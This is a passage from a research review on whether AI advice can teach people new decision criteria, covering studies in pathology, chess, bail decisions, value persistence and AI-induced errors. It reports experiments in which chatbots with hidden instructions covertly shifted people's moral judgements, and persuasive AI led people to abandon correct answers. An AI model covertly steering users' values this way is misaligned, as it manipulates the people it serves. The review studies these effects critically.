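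In both the house price and income experiments, participants could see all the features from the start, so the evidence could change how they used a criterion but could not give them a new one. They were also lay people making low-stakes estimates, not experts making the kind of decision Miller had in mind.

A display of this kind could list quietness as a point for B and against A, next to A's lower rent, without telling the renter which flat to take. She would at least see what she gives up by choosing the quieter flat. But someone would still have to choose the criteria, and a list with nine points for B and two for A would steer her almost as firmly as a recommendation.

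### Comparing the advice with what people would choose

Another approach keeps the recommendation but gives a contrastive explanation, which covers only the differences between the system's choice and the one the person would probably have made. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of the system's choice, including points the person already agrees with. If most renters would take flat A for its rent, an advisor recommending flat B could acknowledge that A is cheaper and then explain why B is better in other respects.

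*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 628 people who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, does little exercise, likes indoor and group activities, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system recommended pilates. The ordinary explanation covered its intensity, its benefits for muscle and flexibility, and Natalie's preference for indoor group activities. In the contrastive version, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which might build more muscle, but that pilates would do more for her flexibility.

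The researchers trained one model on an exercise expert's choices to supply the right answers, and another on lay people's choices to predict the wrong answer people were most likely to choose. A third component found the criteria on which the right exercise and the predicted wrong one differed, and GPT-4 put these into prose.

Participants made five choices alone, then 14 with one of the kinds of help listed below, then five more alone. The system was right in ten of the 14. The last column adjusts for how well people did at the start.

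| Help with the 14 choices | Accuracy with help | Agreed with wrong advice | Accuracy afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 54% | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |

Contrastive explanations did not reliably change how accurate people were while they had AI help, or how often they followed wrong advice. When the system was wrong, people with AI help chose the best exercise 14 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people without help. One reason may be that when the system recommended a wrong exercise, the explanation compared it with another wrong one, so the comparison did not point people to the best exercise.

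Once the help was gone, people who had seen the contrast with the predicted choice did reliably better than people who had seen ordinary explanations. The other two kinds of contrast had no reliable advantage over ordinary explanations. The improvement therefore seems to depend on anticipating a person's likely mistake before she commits to an answer, although the predicted contrast wasn't clearly better than the random one, and the differences among the three could be chance.

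The comparison with people who had no help is less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20 per cent, but only from the groups with AI help, which would tend to make those groups look better. This doesn't explain the difference between contrastive and ordinary explanations, because the rule applied to both groups. The final test also came straight after the practice, so the study can't show how long the improvement lasts.

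Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking benefited more from seeing the predicted contrasts. Afterwards, they chose correctly on their own 52 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for those who scored low. How competent participants felt was unrelated to how much they had learned. A renter who feels that an advisor's reasons have taught her a lot about choosing flats may therefore be wrong.

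This experiment comes closest to testing new criteria, though only indirectly. Participants had read in the description that Natalie wanted flexibility, so they already had the criterion. But anyone drawn to resistance training had probably neglected it, and the explanation focused on it instead of listing it with several others. GPT-4 also added facts that connected an exercise to a goal, such as the benefits of cardio for losing weight. For someone who didn't know this, whether an exercise is good cardio would be a new predictive criterion for a character who wants to lose weight. Participants also chose correctly for new characters, which suggests that they had learned something they could apply, rather than simply deferring to the system.

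Buçinca and colleagues also suggest a design they did not test. The system would point out an aspect of the decision that the person is probably overlooking, without recommending anything. It would tell the renter that she hadn't mentioned noise, and she would have to work out what that meant for flats A and B.

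## When a machine finds a criterion that experts did not have

In a few studies, researchers have trained an AI system on results, such as which patients survived or who won a game, and then worked out which criteria it had learned to use. Some of these criteria seemed new even to experts, whereas most people already know about noise, the criterion in the renter example. The new criteria are predictive, so the experts could check them against outcomes.

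### A pattern in tumour slides

After surgery for bowel cancer, a pathologist examines thin slices of the tumour under a microscope. Doctors use the findings to judge how far the cancer has spread and whether to offer chemotherapy, but patients at the same stage can fare very differently. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, used slides from 3,652 patients to develop an AI system that predicts who will die of the disease. They trained it on images of small square patches of each tumour, together with how long the patient had lived, and didn't specify which features to look for.

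The researchers tested the system on two further groups of 1,239 and 738 patients. Given one patient who had died of the cancer within five years and one who hadn't, the system gave the first a higher risk score about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

A pathologist can't tell from a risk score what to look for. Standard information such as age, tumour depth and spread to the lymph nodes explained only 18 per cent of the variation in the scores, so Wulczyn and colleagues searched for visual patterns that might explain more. They used a second network, trained to judge whether ordinary photographs look alike, to turn each patch into a list of numbers, so that similar patches had similar lists. An algorithm then sorted 100,000 patches into 200 clusters. For each patient, the researchers calculated what share of the tumour fell into each cluster and checked which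 shares were associated with a high risk score.

Together, the 200 clusters explained 73 per cent of the variation in one group of patients and 80 per cent in the other. The top cluster had an average risk score of 2.76 per patch. The next highest scored 0.97, and the riskiest known warning sign, cancer cells inside blood or lymph vessels, scored 1.03. When pathologists looked at patches from the top cluster, they saw small clumps of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. The researchers named this the tumour-adipose feature, or TAF.

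The amount of TAF in a tumour was nearly as informative as the whole system. When a patient who died was compared with one who didn't, the patient who died had more TAF 66 per cent of the time in the first group and 68 per cent in the second. TAF predicted survival even among tumours in the same depth category. This matters because a tumour has to grow deep into the bowel wall to reach much fat, and pathologists already record depth.

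A pattern in one hospital's records can also be an accident. Krogue, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, used the same clustering method to study the spread of bowel cancer to the lymph nodes. Early on, they found that their model was basing its predictions partly on when a slide had been scanned, because most of the cases without spread had been scanned first. They never found out what had changed in the images, and had to drop the earlier scans. Only one of the five features they selected was reliably linked to spread both in later patients from the same hospital and in patients at a second hospital, after adjusting for the other features and the standard information.

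### Teaching pathologists to see it

Five people, including two pathologists, tried to learn TAF from examples. They studied 50 patches from the cluster, practised on 50 more with feedback, and then classified 200 new ones, half of which contained TAF. The pathologists got 87 and 90.5 per cent right, and the other three got between 90 and 95.5 per cent. All five co-authored the study, so they may have known the feature unusually well. The right answers came from the clustering algorithm, so the test showed that people could learn the category, but not that their judgements would predict survival.

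*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested that too. Two pathologists in Monza, Italy, studied examples of TAF, discussed them, and practised on old cases until they used the categories in the same way. Each then scored slides from 258 patients with an ordinary microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes, and they resolved disagreements together. The last column of the table shows the risk of death from any cause at a given time, relative to patients without TAF and adjusted for cancer stage.

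| Extent of TAF | Patients | Relative risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 1 |
| One area | 26 | 0.91 |
| Several areas | 31 | 1.00 |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 |

Only widespread TAF was associated with a higher risk. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.23 to 2.85, but it barely changed (to 1.79) when the researchers also allowed for age, tumour grade and other standard information.

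The two pathologists initially chose the same one of the four categories in 72 per cent of cases, and agreed on whether TAF was widespread in 90 per cent. The second figure needs a correction, because most cases were not widespread and two people guessing in the right proportions would agree about two-thirds of the time. The usual measure is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

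which came to 0.69. Earlier studies of cancer cells in vessels, a sign pathologists routinely look for, found kappas of only 0.23 to 0.28 on standard slides. But these two pathologists worked together and had practised together, so others might agree less.

Google researchers took part in both studies. The company's summary of the project, *Learning from deep learning* (2023), describes the work as the first demonstration, to the company's knowledge, that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning.

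### Pathologists had noticed it too

The feature wasn't entirely new to the profession. At about the same time, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had independently described a similar pattern, which they called SARIFA (stroma areactive invasion front areas). A tumour has SARIFA if, at its advancing edge, a gland or a group of at least five tumour cells directly touches fat cells, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue between them.

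Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, checked the TAF patches that Wulczyn and colleagues had published for SARIFA. Of the 175 patches, 117 (67 per cent) showed it, including all 25 of the most typical ones. None of the 125 patches without TAF did. TAF is therefore the broader category, and includes patches where something separates the tumour from the fat.

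The narrower definition may be better. Among 138 cancers without SARIFA, about a third still had TAF, and these patients didn't have reliably worse outcomes than the rest. This suggests that direct contact with fat is what matters, although about 45 patients are too few to rule out a smaller effect. If so, people using microscopes found a more exact criterion than the algorithm did, though the algorithm had found roughly the right place to look.

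The independent discovery makes it much less likely that TAF was an artifact of one hospital's slides. It also shows that experts could find a very similar criterion without AI, so the case is weaker evidence that machines can supply criteria people would otherwise miss.

*Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026), the latest meta-analysis, found that patients with SARIFA had 1.77 times the risk of dying of their cancer (5,932 patients in seven groups) and 1.53 times the risk of dying from any cause (4,545 patients in five groups). Results were similar across the groups, and kappas for agreement ranged from 0.77 to 0.92. However, two of the four reviewers had helped to develop SARIFA, and there were too few studies to check whether unfavourable results had gone unpublished. The analysis supports TAF only indirectly,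 through TAF's overlap with SARIFA. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026) found, in a sample of over 4,000, that tumours in direct contact with fat were more common among patients whom AI models had rated as high-risk.

### Predicting survival and choosing a treatment

SARIFA is a fairly well-tested marker of poor survival, but nobody has shown that using it leads to better treatment decisions. Suppose patients with the marker have a 40 per cent risk of dying of their cancer and patients without it have a 10 per cent risk. If chemotherapy cuts both risks by a fifth, it saves eight in 100 patients with the marker and two in 100 without it. A doctor could then use the marker to decide who should have chemotherapy despite its side effects. But if tumours with the marker resist the drugs, or if doctors already treat nearly everyone who has it, knowing a patient's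 marker status may change very little.

There is little evidence on this. In one Dutch study, patients with SARIFA lived longer if they had chemotherapy after surgery, while patients without SARIFA gained less or nothing, but the difference in benefit could have been due to chance. An analysis of gene activity predicted that tumours with SARIFA would be relatively resistant to oxaliplatin, a common drug for this cancer. All the studies in the meta-analysis used existing records. Researchers could test whether the marker helps by having some doctors choose treatments with it and others without it, then comparing how their patients do.

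### Ideas from a chess program

Researchers can get answers much faster in chess than in cancer. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) searched AlphaZero for ideas that grandmasters might not have.

When AlphaZero considers a position, each layer of its neural network represents the board as a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists, which they represent as another list of the same length, v. The strength of the concept in a position is then

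v₁ × z₁ + v₂ × z₂ + …

This has the same form as the sum for comparing flats, except that the numbers have no labels such as "rent". To find v, the researchers took a line of play that AlphaZero had rated above several others it had searched. They looked for a v that gave this line a higher value than the others at every step, or a lower value if the concept was something to avoid. They also favoured solutions in which most entries in v were zero, to leave out anything irrelevant.

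This produced far too many candidates, some of them familiar and others useful in only one position. To reduce the number, Schut and colleagues started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

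The novelty test checked whether v was easier to build from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, and it removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would have passed both tests. A concept that passes the novelty test fits AlphaZero's games better than recorded human games, but a player may still have thought of it before.

### What four grandmasters learned

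Four of the world's best players took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and part of its calculations. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The paper gives the scores as percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of puzzles.

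| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

In one early puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to provoke a pawn move, then moved it back to that square. The pawn move exposed the opponent's king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster missed AlphaZero's plan in all four of the first puzzles for the concept and found it in two of the four new ones.

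All four players improved, which would happen at most one time in 16 if nobody had learned anything and the two sets of puzzles were equally hard. But the sets contained different puzzles, and the second may have been easier. There was also no control group to rule out that the players had learned something more general, such as AlphaZero's style of play, or had simply got used to the task. Schut and colleagues had addressed this problem when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, by comparing concept positions with random ones. A second group of grandmasters who studied random positions would have provided the same check. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the version published in 2025, says more cautiously that the results "suggest" an improvement, where the earlier version of the paper says they "show" one.

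Learning an idea didn't always lead players to use it. They often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles and then chose another, perhaps because they trusted their usual strategies more. One player found the right move in an early puzzle about valuing space over material, but rejected the right one in a later puzzle on the same concept.

The concepts also may not be strictly new criteria. The grandmasters called some of the moves new or unnatural, but Schut and colleagues describe AlphaZero as giving less weight to material than people do and more to space and active pieces. Grandmasters already knew about all three, so part of what they learned may have been how to weigh them differently, or when to ignore a familiar rule.

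### Naming what a model sees in a face

The published chess paper also notes that the concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them. The grandmasters could still learn from examples, but a criterion is easier to pass on and argue about once it has a name.

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) developed a way for people to find such names. They studied judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide whether defendants stay in jail until trial. An algorithm that saw only the defendant's mug shot accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions. Its share of all the variation could be much smaller, because much of that variation may not be predictable. Ludwig and Mullainathan then had people interact with the algorithm and suggest what it was responding to in the faces. Two of the features people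 named were how well-groomed and how "heavy-faced" a defendant looked.

These features predict what judges decide, but not whether the decisions are right. A lawyer might use the finding to advise a client to get a haircut, and a court might use it to look for bias, but it gives judges no reason to start considering grooming. A machine-found criterion can only be as good as the outcome the machine learned to predict, so an AI advisor trained on judges' past decisions could present their prejudices as valid criteria.

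### When a machine's strategy outlives the machine

A profession gains a criterion only if people keep teaching it to one another after the machine is gone. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, studied this with 1,155 participants and a puzzle. Players made ten moves through a network, and each link they followed added or subtracted points. Most people avoided losses, which limited them to 2,000 points. Accepting three losses of 50 points gave access to links worth 400 each, for a maximum of 2,650.

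The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were AI programs trained on 1,000 networks. Each player in a later generation saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, then watched and copied that player's moves. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

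Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the better strategy, and it spread from there to four others. In the populations that began with machines, the strategy always reached at least the next generation, and it lasted to the end in nine of 15. Many participants understood what they were doing. In each generation, about 30 to 50 per cent wrote that they were accepting losses on purpose, although nobody had explained this to them. The lead over the all-human populations still shrank, from about 405 points in the first generation that learned from others to about 229 in the last.

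Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery will last if it is hard for people to find, easy for them to learn, and visibly better than what they already do. In their pilot studies, people found simple strategies without help and couldn't pass on very complicated ones. The third condition was important in the main experiment, where 87 per cent of participants copied the highest scorer available to them. In computer simulations with noisier scores, or with learners who paid less attention to scores, good strategies failed to spread or survive.

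A rule about accepting early losses is a strategy rather than a criterion, though it resembles a predictive criterion for judging moves. Participants also saw who had scored well and copied them without hearing any argument for the rule, so the study is evidence about learning from results rather than from an advisor's reasons.

### When there is no score to compare

Pathologists could learn to recognise TAF, grandmasters could practise AlphaZero's ideas, and players could describe the losing moves that proved worthwhile. Each group also had a result to check: a death, AlphaZero's choice of move, or a number of points. AlphaZero's choice is the weakest check because it comes from the same system as the idea, but AlphaZero's record of winning gives players a reason to trust it.

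A new goal criterion can be just as easy to name and teach. The renter can learn what 35 decibels sounds like and which flats are that quiet. But she can't learn from records of past tenants how much weight to give quietness, so she lacks the feedback that helps people recognise a bad advisor. Other renters can't find the best criterion by copying whoever has the highest score, either.

An AI system trained on thousands of tenants' satisfaction ratings might find a criterion nobody had considered, such as whether the kitchen gets morning sun. Researchers could test whether morning sun predicts satisfaction in other buildings. Even if it did, a renter might prefer a cheaper, darker flat so that she could send money to her parents.

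Even the cancer case ends in a choice of this kind. If a trial showed that chemotherapy saves eight in 100 patients with SARIFA, a patient whose tissue slide showed this marker would know much more about what the treatment could do for her. She would still have to decide for herself whether an eight-point better chance of survival is worth months of nausea and perhaps lasting numbness in her hands.

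## Whether acceptance survives counter-arguments and time

The patient might decide that the extra chance of survival is worth the nausea, then change her mind after meeting someone whose hands are still numb two years later. The renter might agree that quietness matters, then disagree once a friend points out what she could do with the money she would save in flat A. These are goal criteria, so no outcome will show which answer was right. The main test left is whether a person still accepts a criterion after hearing the other side. Researchers have mostly run an easier test, checking whether an influence is still present minutes or weeks later.

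### A judgement that has met its counter-arguments

Cailloux and Meinard (2019) formalized the idea of hearing the other side in *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*. They drew on reflective equilibrium, a notion from the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, in which a person revises her opinions until further arguments no longer change them.

The framework starts with a topic, meaning the propositions on which someone wants to take a position, such as "flat B is better than flat A". It also includes a set of arguments, meaning anything that could support one of these propositions or undermine that support. The framework relies on how the person herself sees the arguments, not on an outside standard of quality. Her view can change with what she has heard or forgotten, and even with her mood. Cailloux and Meinard call each such state of mind a perspective.

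| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Supports | She thinks that if the argument holds, she should accept the proposition |
| Trumps | She thinks that one argument makes another ineffective, in at least one perspective or in all of them |
| Decisive argument | No argument trumps it in any perspective |
| Justifiable proposition | At least one decisive argument supports it |
| Untenable proposition | For every argument in its favour, some decisive argument trumps that argument in all perspectives |

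A person's deliberated judgement consists of all the justifiable propositions. It can include things she would deny today, because she may not have heard the decisive argument yet. In one of the paper's examples, someone expects rain because the forecast predicts it, until he hears that forecasts are often wrong. He then hears that they are right more often than wrong, which trumps the objection. His original argument isn't decisive, because the objection trumped it for a while. But a longer argument might be decisive if it admits that forecasts can be wrong and explains why they are still worth following.

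Two incompatible propositions can both be justifiable, as when two equally credible forecasts disagree. The renter's deliberated judgement might likewise include both "A is better" and "B is better". Cailloux and Meinard consider revealing such ties part of an advisor's job.

### An option that wins on every listed criterion

In their example closest to a new criterion, one of two options is better on every criterion on the list. Suppose the renter decides to share with a friend and compares two larger flats, C and D. C scores 80 on rent and 60 on commute, while D scores 60 and 50. C scores higher overall whatever weights she gives the two criteria, so the argument for it seems unanswerable.

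Then someone objects that the list omits fairness, and that C is less fair because the friend would pay half the rent for a tiny bedroom while the other bedroom is large. The objector doesn't dispute any of the scores. If the renter thinks the objection defeats the argument for C, it trumps that argument in at least one perspective, so the argument is no longer decisive.

She might accept fairness as a new criterion and still prefer C to D, provided the friend pays less for the small room. If no argument trumps this longer case for C, "C is better" is part of her deliberated judgement after all.

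She might also change her mind about fairness a week later. The objection then trumps the original argument in some perspectives but not all. Cailloux and Meinard's answerability condition allows a person to waver over whether an objection succeeds only if some further argument trumps that objection. For example, the friend might say that she is hardly ever at home and would be happy with the small room. The renter doesn't meet the condition if nothing answers the objection and she dropped it only because the two had quarrelled.

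### Checking a model by asking the person

An analyst could observe a deliberated judgement directly only by taking the person through every perspective she could ever have. The analyst can instead show her two arguments and ask whether either trumps the other. If she says yes, the analyst learns only that one trumps the other in her current perspective.

The analyst therefore builds a model of which arguments she would accept and how she would respond to objections, and checks three things with her:

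- She agrees that the arguments the model uses really support its conclusions.
- Whenever she thinks an objection trumps one of these arguments, the model contains a reply that she agrees trumps the objection.
- Whenever an argument supports a proposition that the model rejects, the model contains a counter-argument that she agrees trumps it.

Cailloux and Meinard illustrate this with a politician considering whether to promise to spend more on biodiversity than on foreign relations. A large survey suggests that citizens rank the two in that order. The analyst finds two objections and a reply to each. The first objection is that the survey's measure is rough compared with standard economic methods, and the reply is that people's preferences about biodiversity are also rough, so very precise figures would be misleading. The second is that biodiversity is too abstract for people to value, and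 the reply is that abstract notions influence many people's decisions. The analyst then asks the politician whether the survey supports the promise, whether each objection trumps it, and whether each reply trumps the objection. If she rejects a reply, he has to change the model, however good he thinks the reply is.

The paper proves that this procedure works under four conditions. The first is answerability. The second is that when a decisive argument defeats an objection, the person will accept some version of the original argument that the objection no longer trumps, as in the weather example. The third is that no argument faces infinitely many counter-arguments, and the fourth is that no arguments trump one another in endless chains or circles. Under these conditions, every proposition is either justifiable or untenable, and any model that passes the three checks gives the person's deliberated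 judgement.

### Arguments nobody has thought of

These conditions cover all the arguments, and nobody knows every argument. Cailloux and Meinard call the conditions "quite heroic". Even a slightly reworded objection counts as a new argument, and a few ambiguous ones can keep a person going back and forth between the same positions.

"All the arguments" could mean those available around the time of the decision, in which case a deliberated judgement can change as new arguments appear. It could also mean every argument anyone could possibly raise, including undiscovered ones, in which case the judgement is fixed for good but nobody can know what it is. Cailloux and Meinard expect people to use the narrower meaning in practice.

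They also prove a second theorem with weaker conditions, which need to hold only for a smaller set of arguments that covers the topic. Every argument outside the set must be unnecessary, meaning either that an argument in the set trumps it and is not itself trumped by any decisive argument in the set, or that arguments in the set can replace it. A rewording of the complaint about the survey's rough measure, for example, would be unnecessary.

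The arguments considered may well leave out a new criterion. Arguments about rent and commute, for example, may seem to cover the choice between C and D completely until someone mentions fairness. Cailloux and Meinard suggest treating their conditions as assumptions about how people reason, as testable claims, or as rules that the person agrees to follow, such as not changing her mind because of her mood. Under all three approaches, everyone involved could still have overlooked a criterion, so passing the checks is always provisional.

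An AI system that can produce dozens of arguments in a few minutes would be useful for finding objections. But the procedure relies on the person's own verdict on each reply, and Jones and colleagues found that a short conversation with an AI advisor could lead many people to abandon correct answers they had been sure of. A persuasive system could perhaps get the renter to confirm every reply in favour of quietness one day and every reply against it another day. The order and wording of the arguments would matter too. Cailloux and Meinard make a similar point about older experiments in which psychologists gave people arguments for and against the principles of utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. They argue that the meaning of those results depends on how the researchers presented the arguments and whether they included counter-arguments.

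Cailloux and Meinard's framework is theoretical, and they leave its empirical use to later work. It specifies what a researcher would have to ask before saying that someone endorses a criterion. The persistence experiments described below didn't include that question.

### Preferences that change when a property becomes salient

A related theory describes how a new criterion changes a preference, but does not test whether the change lasts or withstands counter-arguments. Dietrich and List (2009) proposed that a person's preferences depend on her motivating reasons and on a "weighing relation" that ranks combinations of reasons. In *Where do preferences come from?!* (2010), they base preferences on the "motivationally salient" properties of the options, meaning those that actually move the person. Her preferences may change when a new property becomes salient.

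Suppose a renter is choosing between flat A, which is cheap, and flat B, which is quiet. While she considers only cheapness, B has nothing in its favour, so she prefers A. Once she also considers quietness, she prefers B if she ranks a quiet flat above a cheap one. She now takes more properties into account, but her ranking of the combinations of properties has not changed.

The model assumes that a stable ranking favouring B existed before anyone mentioned noise, though no one has observed such a ranking. Because of this assumption, the model seems to support the view that a new criterion completes a person's judgement. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016) also uses changes in salience to explain framing effects, so the same change in the model could represent a friend's useful reminder or a landlord's sales pitch. To tell them apart, one would have to ask something like Cailloux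 and Meinard's question, whether the renter would still count quietness after hearing the case against it.

### A shift that had gone by the next task

The evidence on time is mixed. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the effect of talking to a chatbot disappeared within minutes. In the study, 200 US adults each wrote advice on three real dilemmas, with AI involved only in the second. The dilemmas were about a better job in another city, a sports scholarship that a stepfather opposed, and moving out of a household that was short of money. After each piece of advice, participants rated from 1 to 6 how well 19 short descriptions of people described themselves.

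The researchers subtracted the importance of social values, such as caring for others and keeping to tradition, from the importance of personal values, such as achievement and independence. After the second dilemma, people who had talked to ChatGPT had moved 0.43 points further towards personal values than the control group. The figures for Claude and Gemini were 0.38 and 0.31. These are small to medium effects, between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. After the third dilemma, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was reliable.

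The control group had also read considerations written by AI, which restated points already in the dilemma. The experiment therefore compares conversation with reading, and can't show what effect AI advice has compared with no advice. Between the second and third dilemmas, the control group's score rose by 0.11 points, while the chat groups' scores fell by between 0.20 and 0.26. The gap between them narrowed, and roughly a third of that change came from the control group's rise.

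The third questionnaire also followed a new dilemma, and nobody asked participants whether they stood by their earlier advice. A participant might have returned to her usual priorities and still thought that the person with the job offer should take it. The chatbots were instructed not to recommend anything or promote any value, so participants had no explicit position to remember. In an older experiment that the paper cites, a 30-minute exercise meant to strengthen people's concern for others still had a detectable effect four weeks later.

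### Moral judgements two weeks after a chat

A chatbot that argues for a position may have a more lasting effect. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate, from 1 to 9, how immoral the acts in eight scenarios were. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. Participants then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. For four scenarios, the chatbot had secret instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise those below 5. For the other four, it chatted about harmless topics such as whether cats or dogs are better. After 14 to 16 days, 47 participants rated all the scenarios again.

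| Conversation | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter judgement | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient judgement | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated topic | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings show that the shift lasted through the two weeks. The paper's abstract describes the effect as growing stronger during that time, but the further changes after the first day were small enough to be due to chance.

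It is less clear how much of the shift was due to persuasion, because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people rate something again, although Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. Thinking about a case for five minutes might also moderate an extreme opinion, whichever way a chatbot was pushing. The comparison conversations can't rule that out, because they weren't about the scenarios. A chatbot that discussed the same acts even-handedly would have been a better control.

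Participants rated the persuasive chatbot about as likable and convincing as the neutral one, and Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the persuasive chatbot's influence. The ratings are weak evidence for this, since a person can notice that someone is trying to change her mind and still like them. The persuasive chatbot had inconsistent effects on how much punishment participants thought each act deserved. If participants had come to see an act as much worse, one might expect them to want more punishment for it, though the researchers point out that psychologists treat blame and punishment as separate responses.

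The chatbot may have raised considerations that participants had never thought of, but the researchers didn't separate these from familiar ones. Participants still held their new judgements two weeks later, but the researchers hadn't presented them with opposing arguments before the final ratings.

The different questions used in the two experiments help reconcile their results. Teng and colleagues asked about the same acts again, so participants could remember their last rating or the argument behind it. In the other experiment, participants answered questions about general values after a different dilemma, where a view about one job offer was of little use.

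### Errors that outlasted the advice

The influence of AI advice can also last when people have good reason to reject it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had participants diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. Participants knew the rule, for example that a sample with more dark cells than light cells was positive, and had to pass a practice test. Some then saw the label "positive" or "negative" from a fictitious AI system above each picture. The labels were right for five of the six kinds of sample, but always wrong for samples with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light cells. The table shows how often participants got those samples wrong.

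| Experiment | Order of the two phases | Errors in first phase | Errors in second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (199 people in all) | AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| 2 | No AI in either | 6% | 5% |
| 3 (197 people in all) | AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| 3 | No AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI system kept making its mistake after the researchers switched it off. Some also carried the mistake over to new samples that were half dark and half light and so had no right answer. In the third experiment, people who had already used the system classified an average of 3.7 of these five samples in the direction of its error, compared with 2.7 for people who hadn't used it yet.

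Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. Participants may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new criterion from the labels, such as a lower threshold for calling a sample positive. If they learned one, they did so without hearing any argument for it, and it contradicted the rule they had just practised. In the third experiment, 81 per cent of participants had also noticed that the AI system made mistakes. Probably few of them would have defended the lower threshold if someone had described it to them.

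The second phase came straight after the first, so these results don't show what happens over weeks or months. But something similar may happen at work. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026), Vicente and Matute describe a case study of clinicians whose decisions changed after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. The researchers who reported the case believe the clinicians had guessed the model's criteria and adopted them without intending to.

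The 2026 paper also tested whether warnings help. In its first experiment, 175 students did the same task. Beforehand, some read that 20 per cent of the system's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80 per cent were right, and some read nothing about its accuracy. Once the system was off, these groups got 7, 13 and 19 per cent of the critical samples wrong, respectively, though the differences could be due to chance. The students who had read nothing about its accuracy still estimated the system's error rate at 22 per cent, so they could tell roughly how often it was wrong and still follow its bad advice. In later experiments, a general warning about possible errors and biases reduced the number of mistakes people carried over, but people who had the warning and the AI system still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

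### Choices people liked less a few weeks later

Reasons can also influence a choice and then lose their influence. In a study that didn't involve AI, *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), 43 female students looked at five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student then rated the posters and picked one in private to take home.

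Of the students who hadn't given reasons, 95 per cent took a poster of a painting, compared with 64 per cent of those who had. A researcher phoned both groups an average of 25 days later to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. On a scale combining these answers, with an average of about zero, the students who had given reasons scored −0.26 and the others 0.26.

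Wilson and colleagues think people give extra weight to whatever is easy to put into words. The merits of a funny caption are easier to describe than those of a Monet. The students wrote down about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, and their ratings closely matched what their reasons implied. Once they stopped analysing their reasons, their usual way of judging pictures returned and some regretted their choice. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Thinking too much* (1991), students who had analysed why they liked different strawberry jams agreed less with expert ratings than other students did. People can reasonably disagree with experts about jam, so the poster study used the students' own later satisfaction as the standard.

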